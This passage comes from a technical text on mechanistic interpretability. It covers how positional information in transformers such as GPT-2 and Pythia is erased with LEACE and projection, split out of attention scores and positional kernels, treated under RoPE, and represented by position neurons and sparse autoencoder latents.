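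Projection meets the condition only if $V$ spans all the positional means, in which case it matches an earlier method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). With 512 positions, sampling noise alone makes the measured means span up to 511 directions. Meeting the condition exactly would then delete 511 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so projection with any practical $K$ removes position only approximately.

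### Filling in the deleted component

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest edit of the form "multiply by a fixed matrix and add a constant" that meets the condition without knowing the class of each vector:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{c}\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions. $P_{c}$ then projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In effect, LEACE deletes the same directions as a full projection but fills them in with the best linear estimate from the rest of the vector.

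In the 36 per cent example, let $p$ be the contribution of position and $f$ the activation of the feature, with $f$ independent of position. The vector is $(p + 0.6f,\; 0.8f)$. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.75 times the second, which gives $(0.6f,\; 0.8f)$, so it removes position and leaves the feature intact. But if there is also an independent feature with direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and the same variance, the second coordinate no longer helps to predict the first. LEACE then gives the same result as plain projection, and the two features merge.

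Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with SAL by removing part-of-speech information at the input of every layer. They fitted each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones, since each edit changes the vectors in later layers. The table shows the loss in bits per byte. The last column is for a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
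|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

An analyst who used only SAL would overestimate how much the models depend on part of speech. LEACE does less damage, but it still left both Pythia models in the table worse than a model that ignores context. Its losses probably also include some general damage. LEACE can also lengthen vectors, and in early experiments it made their norms grow without limit at some layers. Mixing it with the orthogonal projection solved this.

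Another method, INLP, repeatedly removes the directions that a classifier uses. In BERT, it removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds without fully erasing part of speech, whereas LEACE removed 17. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor and a projection of limited rank.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that SPLINCE, a later variant of LEACE, meets the same condition while preserving the vectors' covariance with a label the analyst wants to keep. When the analyst is removing position, that label might be whether a token is part of a name. SPLINCE can't do this if the label covaries with exactly the same direction as position.

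### Position as a number

Treating position as a class ignores that position 200 is closer to 201 than to 900. If position is instead treated as a single number $t$, LEACE removes only one direction, and its guarantee covers only linear regressions that predict $t$ with squared error.

That is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose one coordinate of the stream follows $\cos(2\pi t/T)$ over a text of $T$ tokens. It is high at both ends and low in the middle, so it has almost no correlation with $t$ and LEACE leaves it nearly unchanged. A linear classifier can still use it to separate the middle from the ends. This may partly explain why Ruscio and colleagues found so little change in attention after removing the one direction that best predicted position.

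One intermediate option is to describe position by several numbers, such as $t$ and a few sines and cosines, and remove the directions that covary with any of them. Another is to group 512 positions into 16 blocks of 32 and erase the block label, which removes at most 15 directions. The guarantee for classes then applies to the blocks, but a token's place within its block may still be predictable.

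### What linear guarantees leave out

A nonlinear component can still detect position when the average activation is the same at every position. Suppose a coordinate is 3 or −3 with equal probability early in the text, and 1 or −1 with equal probability later. Its average is always zero, so a linear predictor can't use it to predict position, but an MLP neuron that activates only when the coordinate is above 2 would respond only to early tokens. Uniform attention produces this kind of pattern, in which values vary less at later positions. Attention scores are also nonlinear in the residual stream, since they multiply a query by a key and both are computed from the stream.

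Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Earlier nonlinear erasure methods worked against the type of predictor they targeted but not against others. Some newer methods are designed to make the vectors statistically independent of the concept.

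The guarantee does not cover every way of scoring a linear predictor. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank pairs better than chance. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 at late positions, and at early positions is 1 for 90 per cent of tokens and −9 for the rest. Its average is zero at both early and late positions, but a random early token has a higher value than a late one 90 per cent of the time.

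Equal averages over all tokens can also hide positional differences within one kind of token. If a coordinate rises with position for nouns and falls equally for verbs, its mean at each position can be zero even though a probe trained only on nouns easily predicts position. An analyst who plans to study one kind of token should therefore test the removal on that kind separately.

### Testing a removal

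A good test fits the projection on one set of texts, trains probes on a second and tests them on a third. All the texts should start at random points in their documents. The analyst should train both a linear probe and a small neural network to predict position, and compare their errors with that of a constant guess.

The analyst then compares the same passage at different positions. In GPT-2, the analyst can change the position numbers directly. In a rotary model, the analyst has to put unrelated text before the passage, which also changes the context. After a successful removal, a token's vectors at two positions should be much closer together than the vectors of different tokens. The comparison with different tokens is needed because a method that deleted everything would make all vectors identical.

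A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In BERT, linear probes detected part of speech best in earlier layers, but erasing it hurt performance most in layer 11. To test whether a model uses position, the analyst puts the vectors back into the stream with position removed, runs the remaining layers and measures the loss. GPT-2's predictions depend on position, so its loss should rise somewhat even if the projection removes position and nothing else.

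Removing $K$ random directions shows how much damage deleting that many dimensions does. This control is lenient, because random directions usually carry little of the stream's variance. A stricter control is to remove $K$ non-positional directions with about the same variance as the positional ones.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The linear probe beats a constant guess | $K$ is too small, or the positional means don't suit the new texts |
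| Only the nonlinear probe beats a constant guess | Position remains in the variance or in its interaction with content |
| Both probes fail, but vectors change when the text moves | The probes missed something, or the change of context matters |
| Loss rises no more than with random directions | Later layers don't need these directions, or can get the information elsewhere |
| Loss rises much more than with either control | The model uses these directions, for position, content or both |
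| Loss rises much more with projection than with subtraction | Projection removed content, or text-specific information such as the address of an earlier token |

Removing position at one layer doesn't stop later layers from writing it back into the stream, so probes should also run at later layers if the aim is to keep position out of the rest of the computation.

### Position projected out of trained models

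Wang deleted the top two directions of $W_{pos}$ from GPT-2 by projection with $K = 2$, at the input of every layer and before the final prediction. For the rotary Pythia models, Wang ran the models on 32 sequences of random tokens, each starting with BOS, and measured the positional means at the middle layer. The first number in each cell below is the share of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences that the deletion destroyed. The second is the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

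| Model | Top two positional directions | Two random directions | Top two directions of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 31.3%, 0.4 | 0.2%, 0.1 | 87.4%, 7.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 32.1%, 4.2 | 3.0%, 0.2 | 42.0%, 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 87.9%, 6.5 | 0.2%, 0.0 | 78.0%, 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 68.1%, 9.3 | 0.2%, 0.0 | 84.5%, 8.2 |

In GPT-2 small, the deletion is fairly selective, but in the Pythia models it ruins prediction in general. A rise of 9.3 nats is close to 10.8 nats, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens.

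The BOS token may explain this. Wang's positional means for Pythia include position 0. If the vector there is as large as in GPT-2 or Llama, the first "positional" direction mostly separates BOS from everything else, and deleting it removes a constant activation that the model needs. The top directions of all activations would then include the same outlier, which fits the similar losses in the last column. Repeating the experiment without position 0 would test this.

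Wang also took the ten directions that the model's weights use most and deleted the two with the highest ratio of positional to token information. This reduced copying in GPT-2 small by 92.3 per cent, almost three times the reduction from deleting the top two positional directions, and raised the text loss by 1.6 nats. Deleting a third and fourth direction as well in the Pythia models raised the text loss by a further 0.5 to 3.8 nats but reduced copying further only in Pythia-2.8B.

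These experiments measured copying and text loss, so they don't show how much positional information remained in the stream. The results for GPT-Neo-125M show why the random control is necessary. Deleting two random directions destroyed 60 to 98 per cent of copying in that model, so Wang left it out of the comparison. A single dimension holds 43 per cent of the variance in the model's residual stream, and a random deletion probably disturbs that dimension enough to do general damage.

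## Separating position from content in attention scores

An analyst who wants to know why a head attends to a token can measure how much position contributes to the attention score, rather than removing position from the residual stream by subtraction or projection. If the query token's vector and the key token's vector are each the sum of a position part and a content part, the score is the sum of four terms, which the analyst can compute separately.

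### Four terms in a score

Write the vector of token $i$ as $x_i = p_i + c_i$, where $p_i$ is the position part and $c_i$ is everything else. In GPT-2's first layer, $p_i$ can be the row of $W_{pos}$, and in later layers it can be the positional mean. With $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$ and the LayerNorm scale treated as constant, the score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i M x_j^{\top} = \underbrace{p_i M p_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-position}} + \underbrace{p_i M c_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-content}} + \underbrace{c_i M p_j^{\top}}_{\text{content-position}} + \underbrace{c_i M c_j^{\top}}_{\text{content-content}}$$

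The query's part comes first in each name. The position-content term, for example, measures how much a query's position $i$ raises or lowers its attention score for a key with content $c_j$, whatever the query token is.

Suppose vectors have only two coordinates, position and content. The current token is $(2, 1)$, the previous token is $(1, 2)$, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

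The table gives each term for a query from the current token, with the exponential of the term beside it.

| Term | Previous token | Exponential | Current token | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-position | 1 | 2.72 | 2 | 7.39 |
| Position-content | 1 | 2.72 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| Content-position | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1 | 2.72 |
| Content-content | 2 | 7.39 | 1 | 2.72 |
| Whole score | 4.5 (sum) | 90.0 (product) | 4.5 (sum) | 90.0 (product) |

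The head gives both tokens the same attention weight, so a plot of the weights would show no difference. But the previous token's score comes mostly from content, while position contributes more to the current token's score.

The softmax exponentiates a sum of terms, so each term becomes a factor in the attention weight. Lowering the position-position term by 3 divides a token's weight before normalisation by about 20, whatever the token is. The content terms would have to rise by 3 to offset this.

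The softmax also cancels any term that is the same for every key, so a term can be large and still have no effect on attention. The analyst should therefore compare how much each term varies between keys. The same rule applies to the overall average $\mu$, which the expansion above leaves out. Terms with $\mu$ on the key's side cancel, but the term $\mu M p_j^{\top}$ remains and adds the same position-dependent bias to every query's scores.

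*Geometry without Position?* (2026) gives the same expansion for image models with additive position embeddings and predicts that the two mixed terms will be smaller on average than the position-position term. This may not hold for a particular head, because $M$ can make a mixed term large even when the position and content directions are orthogonal.

### Which term explains a head

Song and Zhong plotted the four terms for individual heads in GPT-2 and BLOOM. They used positional means for the position part and the text average plus the remainder for the content part. They show three kinds of attention that occur in induction. The position-position term accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens. The content-content term accounts for attention to earlier copies of the current token and to the token after an earlier copy, which is where an induction head must attend.

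They conclude that induction heads match token information and do not memorise relative positions. The result also supports the previous-token algorithm over the pointer algorithm, in which an induction head looks for a copied position vector. That vector differs from text to text, so it would belong to the query's content part, while the key's own position would belong to its position part. The pointer algorithm would therefore produce a match in the content-position term, but the match appears in the content-content term.

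The evidence is a set of plots of selected heads. Song and Zhong call these heads representative because many similar ones appear in both models, but they do not report how many heads each term dominates. An analyst could count them by deleting one term at a time before the softmax and measuring how much each head's attention pattern changes.

### Heads whose positional part peaks at the current token

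For each head in GPT-2 small and each query position, Song and Zhong found the key position with the highest position-position score among those the causal mask allows. In more than 43 per cent of the 144 heads, this was the current token's own position for more than 80 per cent of query positions. These heads were most common in the early layers.

One proposed explanation for why so many heads attend locally is that positional means change smoothly from one position to the next, so the position-position scores do too. If the score is highest at the current token, the tokens just before it must also have high scores.

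The count is weaker evidence than it seems. Song and Zhong added $\mu$ to every positional mean before computing the scores, because this made peaks at the current token more common. The addition brings in the shared preference $\mu M p_j^{\top}$. If that preference rises steadily along the text, it is always highest at the current token, because the mask has removed every later one. A head can therefore pass the test without comparing the two positions. Kamoda and colleagues found a steadily rising positional term of this kind in GPT-2's first layer. The count also doesn't measure the height of the peak, so a head passes whether it favours the current token by 0.01 or by 10.

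The figures on smoothness need a similar correction, because they include a constant that the softmax cancels. The ten lowest frequencies account for 99.9 per cent of the position-position scores and 91.2 per cent of the complete scores. But the lowest frequency is that constant, and it accounts for 84.0 per cent of the complete scores by itself. The other nine account for 7.2 of the remaining 16 points, or 45 per cent. Smooth positional effects therefore drive much of the attention in GPT-2, but not nearly all of it.

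### A low-rank part and a diagonal part

Song and Zhong also looked for the split between position and content in the weights. They propose that for most heads

$$M \approx V L V^{\top} + D + \text{noise}$$

As in the projection, $V$ holds the main positional directions. $L$ is a small matrix, and $D$ is diagonal. In a test of this structure, the diagonal of $M$ was set aside, the rest was rotated so that the positional directions came first, and small entries were set to zero. In many heads of GPT-2, most of the remaining entries were in the block for the first 20 or so directions.

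In the ideal case, $D$ is a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, and position and content lie in subspaces at right angles. If $\ell_i = p_i V$ holds the coordinates of $p_i$ along the positional directions, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \ell_i L\, \ell_j^{\top} + \lambda\, p_i p_j^{\top} + \lambda\, c_i c_j^{\top}$$

The mixed terms vanish, leaving a low-rank part that can implement any rule about positions and a diagonal part that raises or lowers attention to tokens whose content resembles the query's. Song and Zhong also prove a more general version, in which $M$ is a sum of four parts, each built from a few position or content directions. The exponential of the score then splits into four factors with separate weights, with a relative error at most proportional to the largest overlap between the position and content directions. So training could adjust how a head uses position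 without changing how it matches content.

Each head in GPT-2 small has queries and keys of 64 entries, so $M$ has a rank of at most 64, whereas a multiple of the identity in 768 dimensions has a rank of 768. The "noise" must therefore cancel the diagonal part along most directions. The diagonal part describes only a statistical tendency for similar vectors to score higher.

A diagonal matrix also compares each coordinate only with the same coordinate in the other vector. This suits a head that attends to earlier occurrences of the current token, but an induction head has to match the current token with a copy of its content that an earlier head wrote in different directions. This requires large off-diagonal entries outside the positional block, which are treated as noise in the formula. Song and Zhong call the account heuristic and leave its use in analysing heads to future work.

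### Positional kernels

Four terms are more than an analyst needs when the query is fixed. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, splits only the keys. He assumes that the key at position $i$ is a content term, which depends on the token there, plus a static position term, which is the same for every text:

$$k_i \approx E(x_i) + P(i)$$

For a query $q$ at position $n$, the attention weights then become

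$$a_{ni} = \frac{\text{pos}_i\; e^{q\cdot E(x_i)/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j} \text{pos}_j\; e^{q\cdot E(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{pos}_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot P(i)/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j} e^{q\cdot P(j)/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The values $\text{pos}_i$ form the positional kernel. In the first layer, the kernel is the pattern the head would produce if every token had the same content. It combines the position-position and content-position terms, and the other two terms make up the content factor. In the worked example, the kernel gives the previous token 18 per cent and the current token 82 per cent. Their content factors are 20.1 and 4.5, so each token receives 50 per cent of the final attention.

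Splitting the keys into position and content is only approximate in GPT-2, because LayerNorm divides both by a shared scale. Gibson tested the approximation on 100 web texts. For the six heads he studied most closely, the approximate attention pattern typically put about 5 per cent of the attention on different tokens from the true pattern.

He found three kernel shapes in the first layer of GPT-2 small:

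| Kernel | Heads | Where the kernel puts its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 3, 4, 7 | mostly the last five or so tokens |
| Slowly decaying | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | roughly the last 50 tokens |
| Close to uniform | 5, 11 | the whole text so far |

The kernels keep their shape when the query position changes, and they change little when the query token changes. An analyst can therefore describe a head's kernel once instead of separately for each of 50,000 query tokens. This stability also implies that the content-position term in these heads depends only weakly on the query token.

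Kernels can distinguish heads that attend to similar content. Heads 1 and 5 both attend to earlier copies of the current token. Head 1's kernel decays slowly, so the head attends mainly to recent copies, while head 5's kernel is nearly uniform, so the head attends to copies anywhere in the text.

### Heads that summarise recent text

The denominator of the attention formula depends on every token so far, which makes a head hard to analyse from its weights. Gibson argues that it is nearly constant for some heads. It is an average of the content factors, weighted by the kernel, and if the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, its variance is roughly

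$$\text{Var}(\text{denominator}) \approx \text{Var}(\text{content factor}) \sum_i \text{pos}_i^2$$

For a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens, the squared weights sum to $1/m$. If the content factor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator has a standard deviation of 0.07 with 50 tokens and 0.22 with five. So the denominator is stable for heads with broad kernels and weak content preferences.

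Six of the slowly decaying heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) meet this description. Gibson fixed the current token as "the", at position 512, took the denominators from a single "calibration text", and replaced the six similar kernels with their median. The combined input from these heads to neuron $j$ in the first MLP then becomes a weighted tally of tokens:

$$\text{input}_j \approx \sum_i \text{pos}_i\; g_j(x_i)$$

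Here $g_j(x)$ is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary that the analyst can compute from the weights and the calibration text. Listing the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers shows what kind of text activates the neuron. For neuron 704, the highest include "favour", "centre" and "London", and the lowest include "favor", "center" and "Texas", so the neuron seems to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. The neuron had not activated on the calibration text, and Gibson found it without needing a large collection of texts.

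In this analysis, position sets how much each earlier token counts, and this weighting is the same for all six heads. Word order has no other effect, so these heads can help the first MLP distinguish only between contexts that contain different words.

Across 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads and left a median of 14 per cent of the variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.95 would by itself leave only about 10 per cent unexplained, so part of the error is probably systematic. Common function words are one cause, because heads 0, 6 and 8 give them unusual weight to varying degrees. The Bible has an abnormal share of such words, and the approximation consistently underestimated the input to a neuron that responds to religious texts. Computer code shifts the denominators of heads 6 and 8, so Gibson suggests calibrating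 on code when studying code. All these tests used "the" as the current token, so accuracy for other tokens is less certain.

### When the keys do not split

The assumption makes a testable prediction. If two words could stand at the same earlier position, the ratio of the weights they would get before normalisation is

$$\frac{e^{q\cdot (E(w_1) + P(i))/\sqrt{d}}}{e^{q\cdot (E(w_2) + P(i))/\sqrt{d}}} = e^{q\cdot (E(w_1) - E(w_2))/\sqrt{d}}$$

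which does not depend on $i$. An analyst can put each word at several positions, with the query fixed, and compare the scores. If the difference between the words' scores changes with position, each word has its own kernel.

A single kernel is misleading when the effect of position depends on the token. Opposite trends for nouns and verbs can cancel in the average key, as they can in a positional mean, so the kernel looks uniform even though the scores for both vary with position. A single list of the tokens the head attends to most would also be wrong, because the list would depend on the tokens' positions.

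This is a larger risk in later layers, where no row of $W_{pos}$ gives the static term. Averaging each head's keys at each position estimates this term, and about 500 texts give stable kernels. The average isolates position only if the content term has the same mean at every position. The first few tokens break this condition because of attention sinks, so the analyst should leave them out and record separately how much attention they receive. A representation such as "third word of the fifth sentence" also breaks the condition, because it varies with position but differs from text to text. The estimate would assign most of this information to content.

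Kernels from later layers are still useful as a first description. Heads 0, 1 and 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small are induction heads, and their kernels are close to uniform. That agrees with Song and Zhong's finding that content explains induction.

### Why rotary scores do not split

ALiBi and the T5 bias fit the kernel scheme even better than GPT-2 does. In the first layer, the kernel is the softmax of their distance biases, so no approximation for LayerNorm is needed.

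RoPE rotates the query and key instead of adding to the score, so the effect of distance depends on their content. Take one pair of coordinates that turns by 30° per token and the query $(2, 0)$. A key $(1, 0)$ that stands $d$ tokens back and a key $(0, 1)$ at the same place get the scores

$$2\cos(30°\,d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\sin(30°\,d)$$

At distance 0 the scores are 2 and 0, so the first word gets 7.4 times as much weight as the second before normalisation. At distance 3 the scores are 0 and 2, so the second word gets 7.4 times as much as the first. A positional kernel would require the ratio of the first word's weight to the second's to be the same at every distance.

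Gibson points out that a rotary head could in principle detect repeated tokens at even positions and act as an induction head at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models did not rule this out. Analysts usually describe a head's function without mentioning position, but in a rotary model they would have to check that this is justified. If the kernel changes only slightly from key to key, an approximate version of Gibson's analysis still works.

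One can always write a rotary score as its value at distance zero plus a correction. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses this form, which in the notation above, with $R_\Delta$ for the rotation at distance $\Delta$, is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, x_i W_Q\,(R_{\Delta} - I)\, W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$$

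The second term contains all the effects of distance, but it also depends on both tokens' content. In the example, the correction at distance 3 is $-2$ for the first key and $+2$ for the second.

Bento measures how large the correction can get relative to the first term. For each head, he divides the squared size of the matrix in the second term by that of the matrix in the first, and averages the result over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this measure had a rank correlation of $-0.55$ to $-0.74$ with how strongly a head performed induction on repeated random tokens. In every model, the ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 30 per cent on this measure, and in one model they were in the lowest 7 per cent. Induction heads therefore tend to have weights that rotation hardly affects, so the score at distance zero is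 a fair description of them.

Bento calls the measure one of capacity, since a head with a high value may not use position if its inputs never use the directions that rotate. He also rescaled the rotations in Mistral-7B with YaRN, a method for extending the context. Rescaling all heads raised perplexity on 512 tokens from 7.63 to 19.37, and rescaling only the half with the highest values raised it to 12.92. He reports no run with the other half or a random half, so the increase may only be smaller because he rescaled fewer heads.

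### A test of the coupling between content and position

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compare the two ways of combining position with content. For additive schemes they use the four-term sum, plus a bias for distance in T5 and ALiBi. For RoPE they write all four terms multiplied by a common factor that depends on distance:

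$$s_{ij} = \text{Re}\Big[\big(\text{pp} + \text{pc} + \text{cp} + \text{cc}\big)\, e^{\mathrm{i}(i-j)\theta}\Big]$$

The letters stand for the four terms, in complex form, and the upright $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit.

The formula is exact for one pair of coordinates. A real head has many pairs that rotate at different speeds, so no single factor can represent them all. Suppose two pairs each contribute 1 before rotation. If one turns by 180° while the other hardly moves, their sum is close to 0, but multiplying their original total of 2 by a single factor of length 1 always gives a result of length 2. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) gives the exact form, a sum with one term for each rotation speed. In each term, RoPE still multiplies content by position.

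Gu and colleagues then trained small models with six layers of 16 heads on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model has to report how far apart two trigger words are in a random sequence, which requires combining the tokens' identities with their positions. In the second, the model counts occurrences of 20 trigger words, for which position is irrelevant.

On the distance task, RoPE learned fastest and reached 92.6 per cent accuracy on new examples. Additive position embeddings came second. ALiBi did poorly, and the T5-style bias failed, as did the model without position encoding, which reached 3.5 per cent. On the counting task, ALiBi did worst. The text describes RoPE as nearly matching the models without a positional bias there, but the figures are 69.4 per cent for RoPE and 77.7 per cent for no encoding.

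The rotary model relied mainly on one first-layer head for the distance task. Switching off that head lowered accuracy by about 60 per cent, while switching off any other head made little difference. Gu and colleagues call this the "single-head deposit pattern" and found it again in an eight-layer model. When they applied rotation to only one or two heads, the model still performed almost as well. They did not see the pattern in the model without position encoding, but that comparison means little because the model's accuracy was only 3.5 per cent, so switching off a head could barely lower it.

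They also offer a proof that the pattern is inherent in RoPE. It shows that the training signal for a distance has a positive lower bound in a rotary model, and that this signal can cancel out under ALiBi. However, the derivation of the lower bound doesn't use the rotation, so the bound would also hold for ALiBi under the same assumptions. The cancellation relies on a specially constructed batch of examples. The experiments are the better evidence, though they cover only one kind of task in small models.

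Gu and colleagues tested where the models store positional information. At each layer, they removed the original position vectors from the stream and compared the damage with that from removing random vectors of the same length. In the additive model, removing the position vectors did more harm at every layer. In a model with both additive embeddings and RoPE, the difference vanished after layer 2. They infer that RoPE moves positional information out of the stream and into the query and key weights. But a layer can rewrite position in new directions, as GPT-2's first layer does, and removing the original vectors would not detect this. Ruscio and colleagues' measurements suggest that the streams of trained rotary models do contain positional information.

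### Heads with rotated and unrotated parts

Some architectures rotate only part of each query and key, so the score again splits exactly into the sum of a rotated part and an unrotated part. The exponential turns this sum into a product. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention works this way. In Gu and colleagues' tests, it reached 88.3 per cent on the distance task and 97.4 per cent on the counting task, and no single head was essential.

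*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses the split to analyse a head that helps a model close brackets. The head has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates. It attended most strongly to the matching opening bracket in 17.6 per cent of cases. This fell to 15.3 per cent when attention was recomputed from the unrotated coordinates alone, and to 0.04 per cent from the rotated coordinates alone. The unrotated coordinates can still carry any positional information stored in the residual stream, so this result does not prove that the head matches content.

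A second test held position fixed. The experimenters replaced the key at the matching bracket with a key from the same position in another sequence, which had a different type of bracket there. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. The rotation was the same in both cases, so the drop must come from the key's content.

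## Position in sparse autoencoders and neurons

Position can also mislead an analyst who labels an MLP neuron or a sparse autoencoder latent by reading the texts that activate it most. Some GPT-2 neurons respond to position, and autoencoders trained on activations from GPT-2 and from rotary models learn latents that do too.

### Position neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random weights. They correlated the activations of neurons in different copies over 100 million tokens. Depending on the model, only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had close counterparts in the other copies. These include a family of position neurons, whose activation depends on the token's absolute position, not on the token or its context. Since position neurons recur in separately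 trained copies, they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

To find position neurons, the researchers measured the mutual information between a neuron's activation $A$ and the token's position $T$:

$$I(A;T) = H(A) - H(A\mid T)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the activation, and $H(A\mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the position is known. Unlike a correlation, this measure also detects activations that rise and fall several times along the text. The neurons found this way had various positional patterns, including waves, and were concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Voita and colleagues had used the same measure in 2023 to find similar neurons in OPT models.

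Mutual information cannot tell position from document structure, so an analyst should repeat the test on random tokens.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues find these neurons somewhat surprising, because GPT-2 could store the same output directly in $W_{pos}$, with less variation from token to token. One possible reason GPT-2 uses neurons instead is that the first layer's attention heads read $W_{pos}$ but not the output of any neuron, so a position neuron can give later layers a signal without affecting those heads. This would fit the evidence from attention sinks, where later heads rely on the position signal after the first MLP has rewritten it, not on the original rows of $W_{pos}$.

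### How a dictionary represents a curve

Every token has a position, so a sparse autoencoder has a positional part to reconstruct at every token. Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle of radius 1:

$$p(i) = (\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i)$$

Latent activations cannot be negative, so it takes two latents with opposite directions to cover one axis. Four latents along the axes reconstruct every point exactly, but two of them are active at almost every position. The dictionary can instead tile the circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents, each of which covers a range of positions, and activate only the nearest one. If the angle to the nearest latent is $\phi$, the best activation is $\cos\phi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\phi$. Averaged over the circle, this gives:

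| Dictionary | Latents | Active at each position | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed pairs | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Tiles | 8 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.97 |
| Tiles | 16 | 1 | 1.3% | 0.99 |
| Tiles | 32 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.00 |

Tiling uses more dictionary entries but fewer active latents. TopK autoencoders allow only a fixed number of active latents per token, and tiling leaves one more of them for content. Other autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations, which is about a fifth lower with tiling. A large dictionary with spare entries should therefore tile a curved position signal.

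If the position vectors instead run along a straight line and the autoencoder's bias sits at the midpoint, an opposed pair of dense latents can reconstruct them exactly with only one latent active at a time, so tiles would have no advantage. One latent's activation grows towards the end of the text, and the other's grows towards the beginning. GPT-2 autoencoders contain both tiles and dense pairs.

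### Tiles in GPT-2's first residual stream

At layer 0, the stream is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so an analyst can list every possible input to the autoencoder. For one with 24,576 latents and a training length of 128 tokens, there are $50{,}257 \times 128$, or about 6.4 million, inputs within that length. Running all of them gives the activation $f_k(t,i)$ of each latent $k$ for every token $t$ and position $i$. The highest average activation at any one position serves as a position score:

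$$\text{score}_k = \max_{i<128}\ \frac{1}{50{,}257}\sum_t f_k(t,i)$$

A latent for one word is active on very few of the 50,257 tokens, so its average activation is close to zero at every position. A latent that responds to position 40 regardless of the token has a high average at that position. The scores fall off quickly, and only about 50 latents count as positional. Most of them respond to a range of positions, with activation that rises to a peak within the range and then falls.

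When a fixed token's position changes, the autoencoder's latents for that token keep nearly the same activation, while different positional latents, which are weaker, activate at different positions. The dictionary therefore separates content from position fairly well, as expected from the small overlap between $W_E$ and $W_{pos}$.

There are fewer positional latents than positions because neighbouring rows of $W_{pos}$ are so similar that separate latents for them would reduce the error very little. A wider dictionary would probably divide the curve more finely, so the number 50 reflects the size of the dictionary as much as it reflects GPT-2.

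The score is also high for a latent that is active on every token, although such a latent carries no positional information. Scoring each latent by the difference between its highest and lowest averages would avoid this.

### Failure beyond the training length

After position 127, the same autoencoder's reconstructions become much worse than a random vector of similar length. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the original, so its squared error is about twice the original's squared length, or twice the error from returning zero. The autoencoder must therefore be adding large wrong vectors, not just missing the new position vectors.

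The cause is visible in the encoder. With the autoencoder's biases collected in $b_k$, the activation of latent $k$ is

$$f_k(t,i) = \max\big(0,\ w_k\cdot W_E[t] + w_k\cdot W_{pos}[i] + b_k\big)$$

For a content latent, training can keep $w_k\cdot W_{pos}[i]$ nearly constant over the first 128 rows and set $b_k$ to offset it, but no training example constrains this product for later rows. The first 128 positions cover only about a quarter of a turn of GPT-2's helix, so many later rows point in directions absent from the autoencoder's training data.

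Suppose a latent for the arrow "->" has a token term of 5 for the arrow and 1 for "leep", a bias of −2, and a position term of 0 during training. Its activation is 3 on the arrow and 0 on "leep". If the position term is 2 at some later position, the activations become 5 and 1, so the latent is active on a word unrelated to arrows. These numbers are invented, but a latent in this autoencoder does respond to arrows and, late in the text, to "leep".

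Positional latents fail in a similar way. Each covers a short range during training, but some activate again at much later positions, so the decoder adds position vectors from the beginning of the text. The remaining error also includes the parts of the new rows that no latent represents. An analyst who collected a latent's strongest examples from 1,024-token texts could therefore see both real and false activations and conclude that the latent has several meanings.

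Autoencoders for GPT-2's later layers, also trained on 128-token sequences, have the same problem. Their number of active latents and reconstruction error rise sharply beyond that length. The problem is worst in about layers 1 to 4, while the autoencoder for the final layer's output works reasonably well up to about 200 tokens. Replacing the residual stream with the reconstructions also makes GPT-2's next-token predictions worse at late positions.

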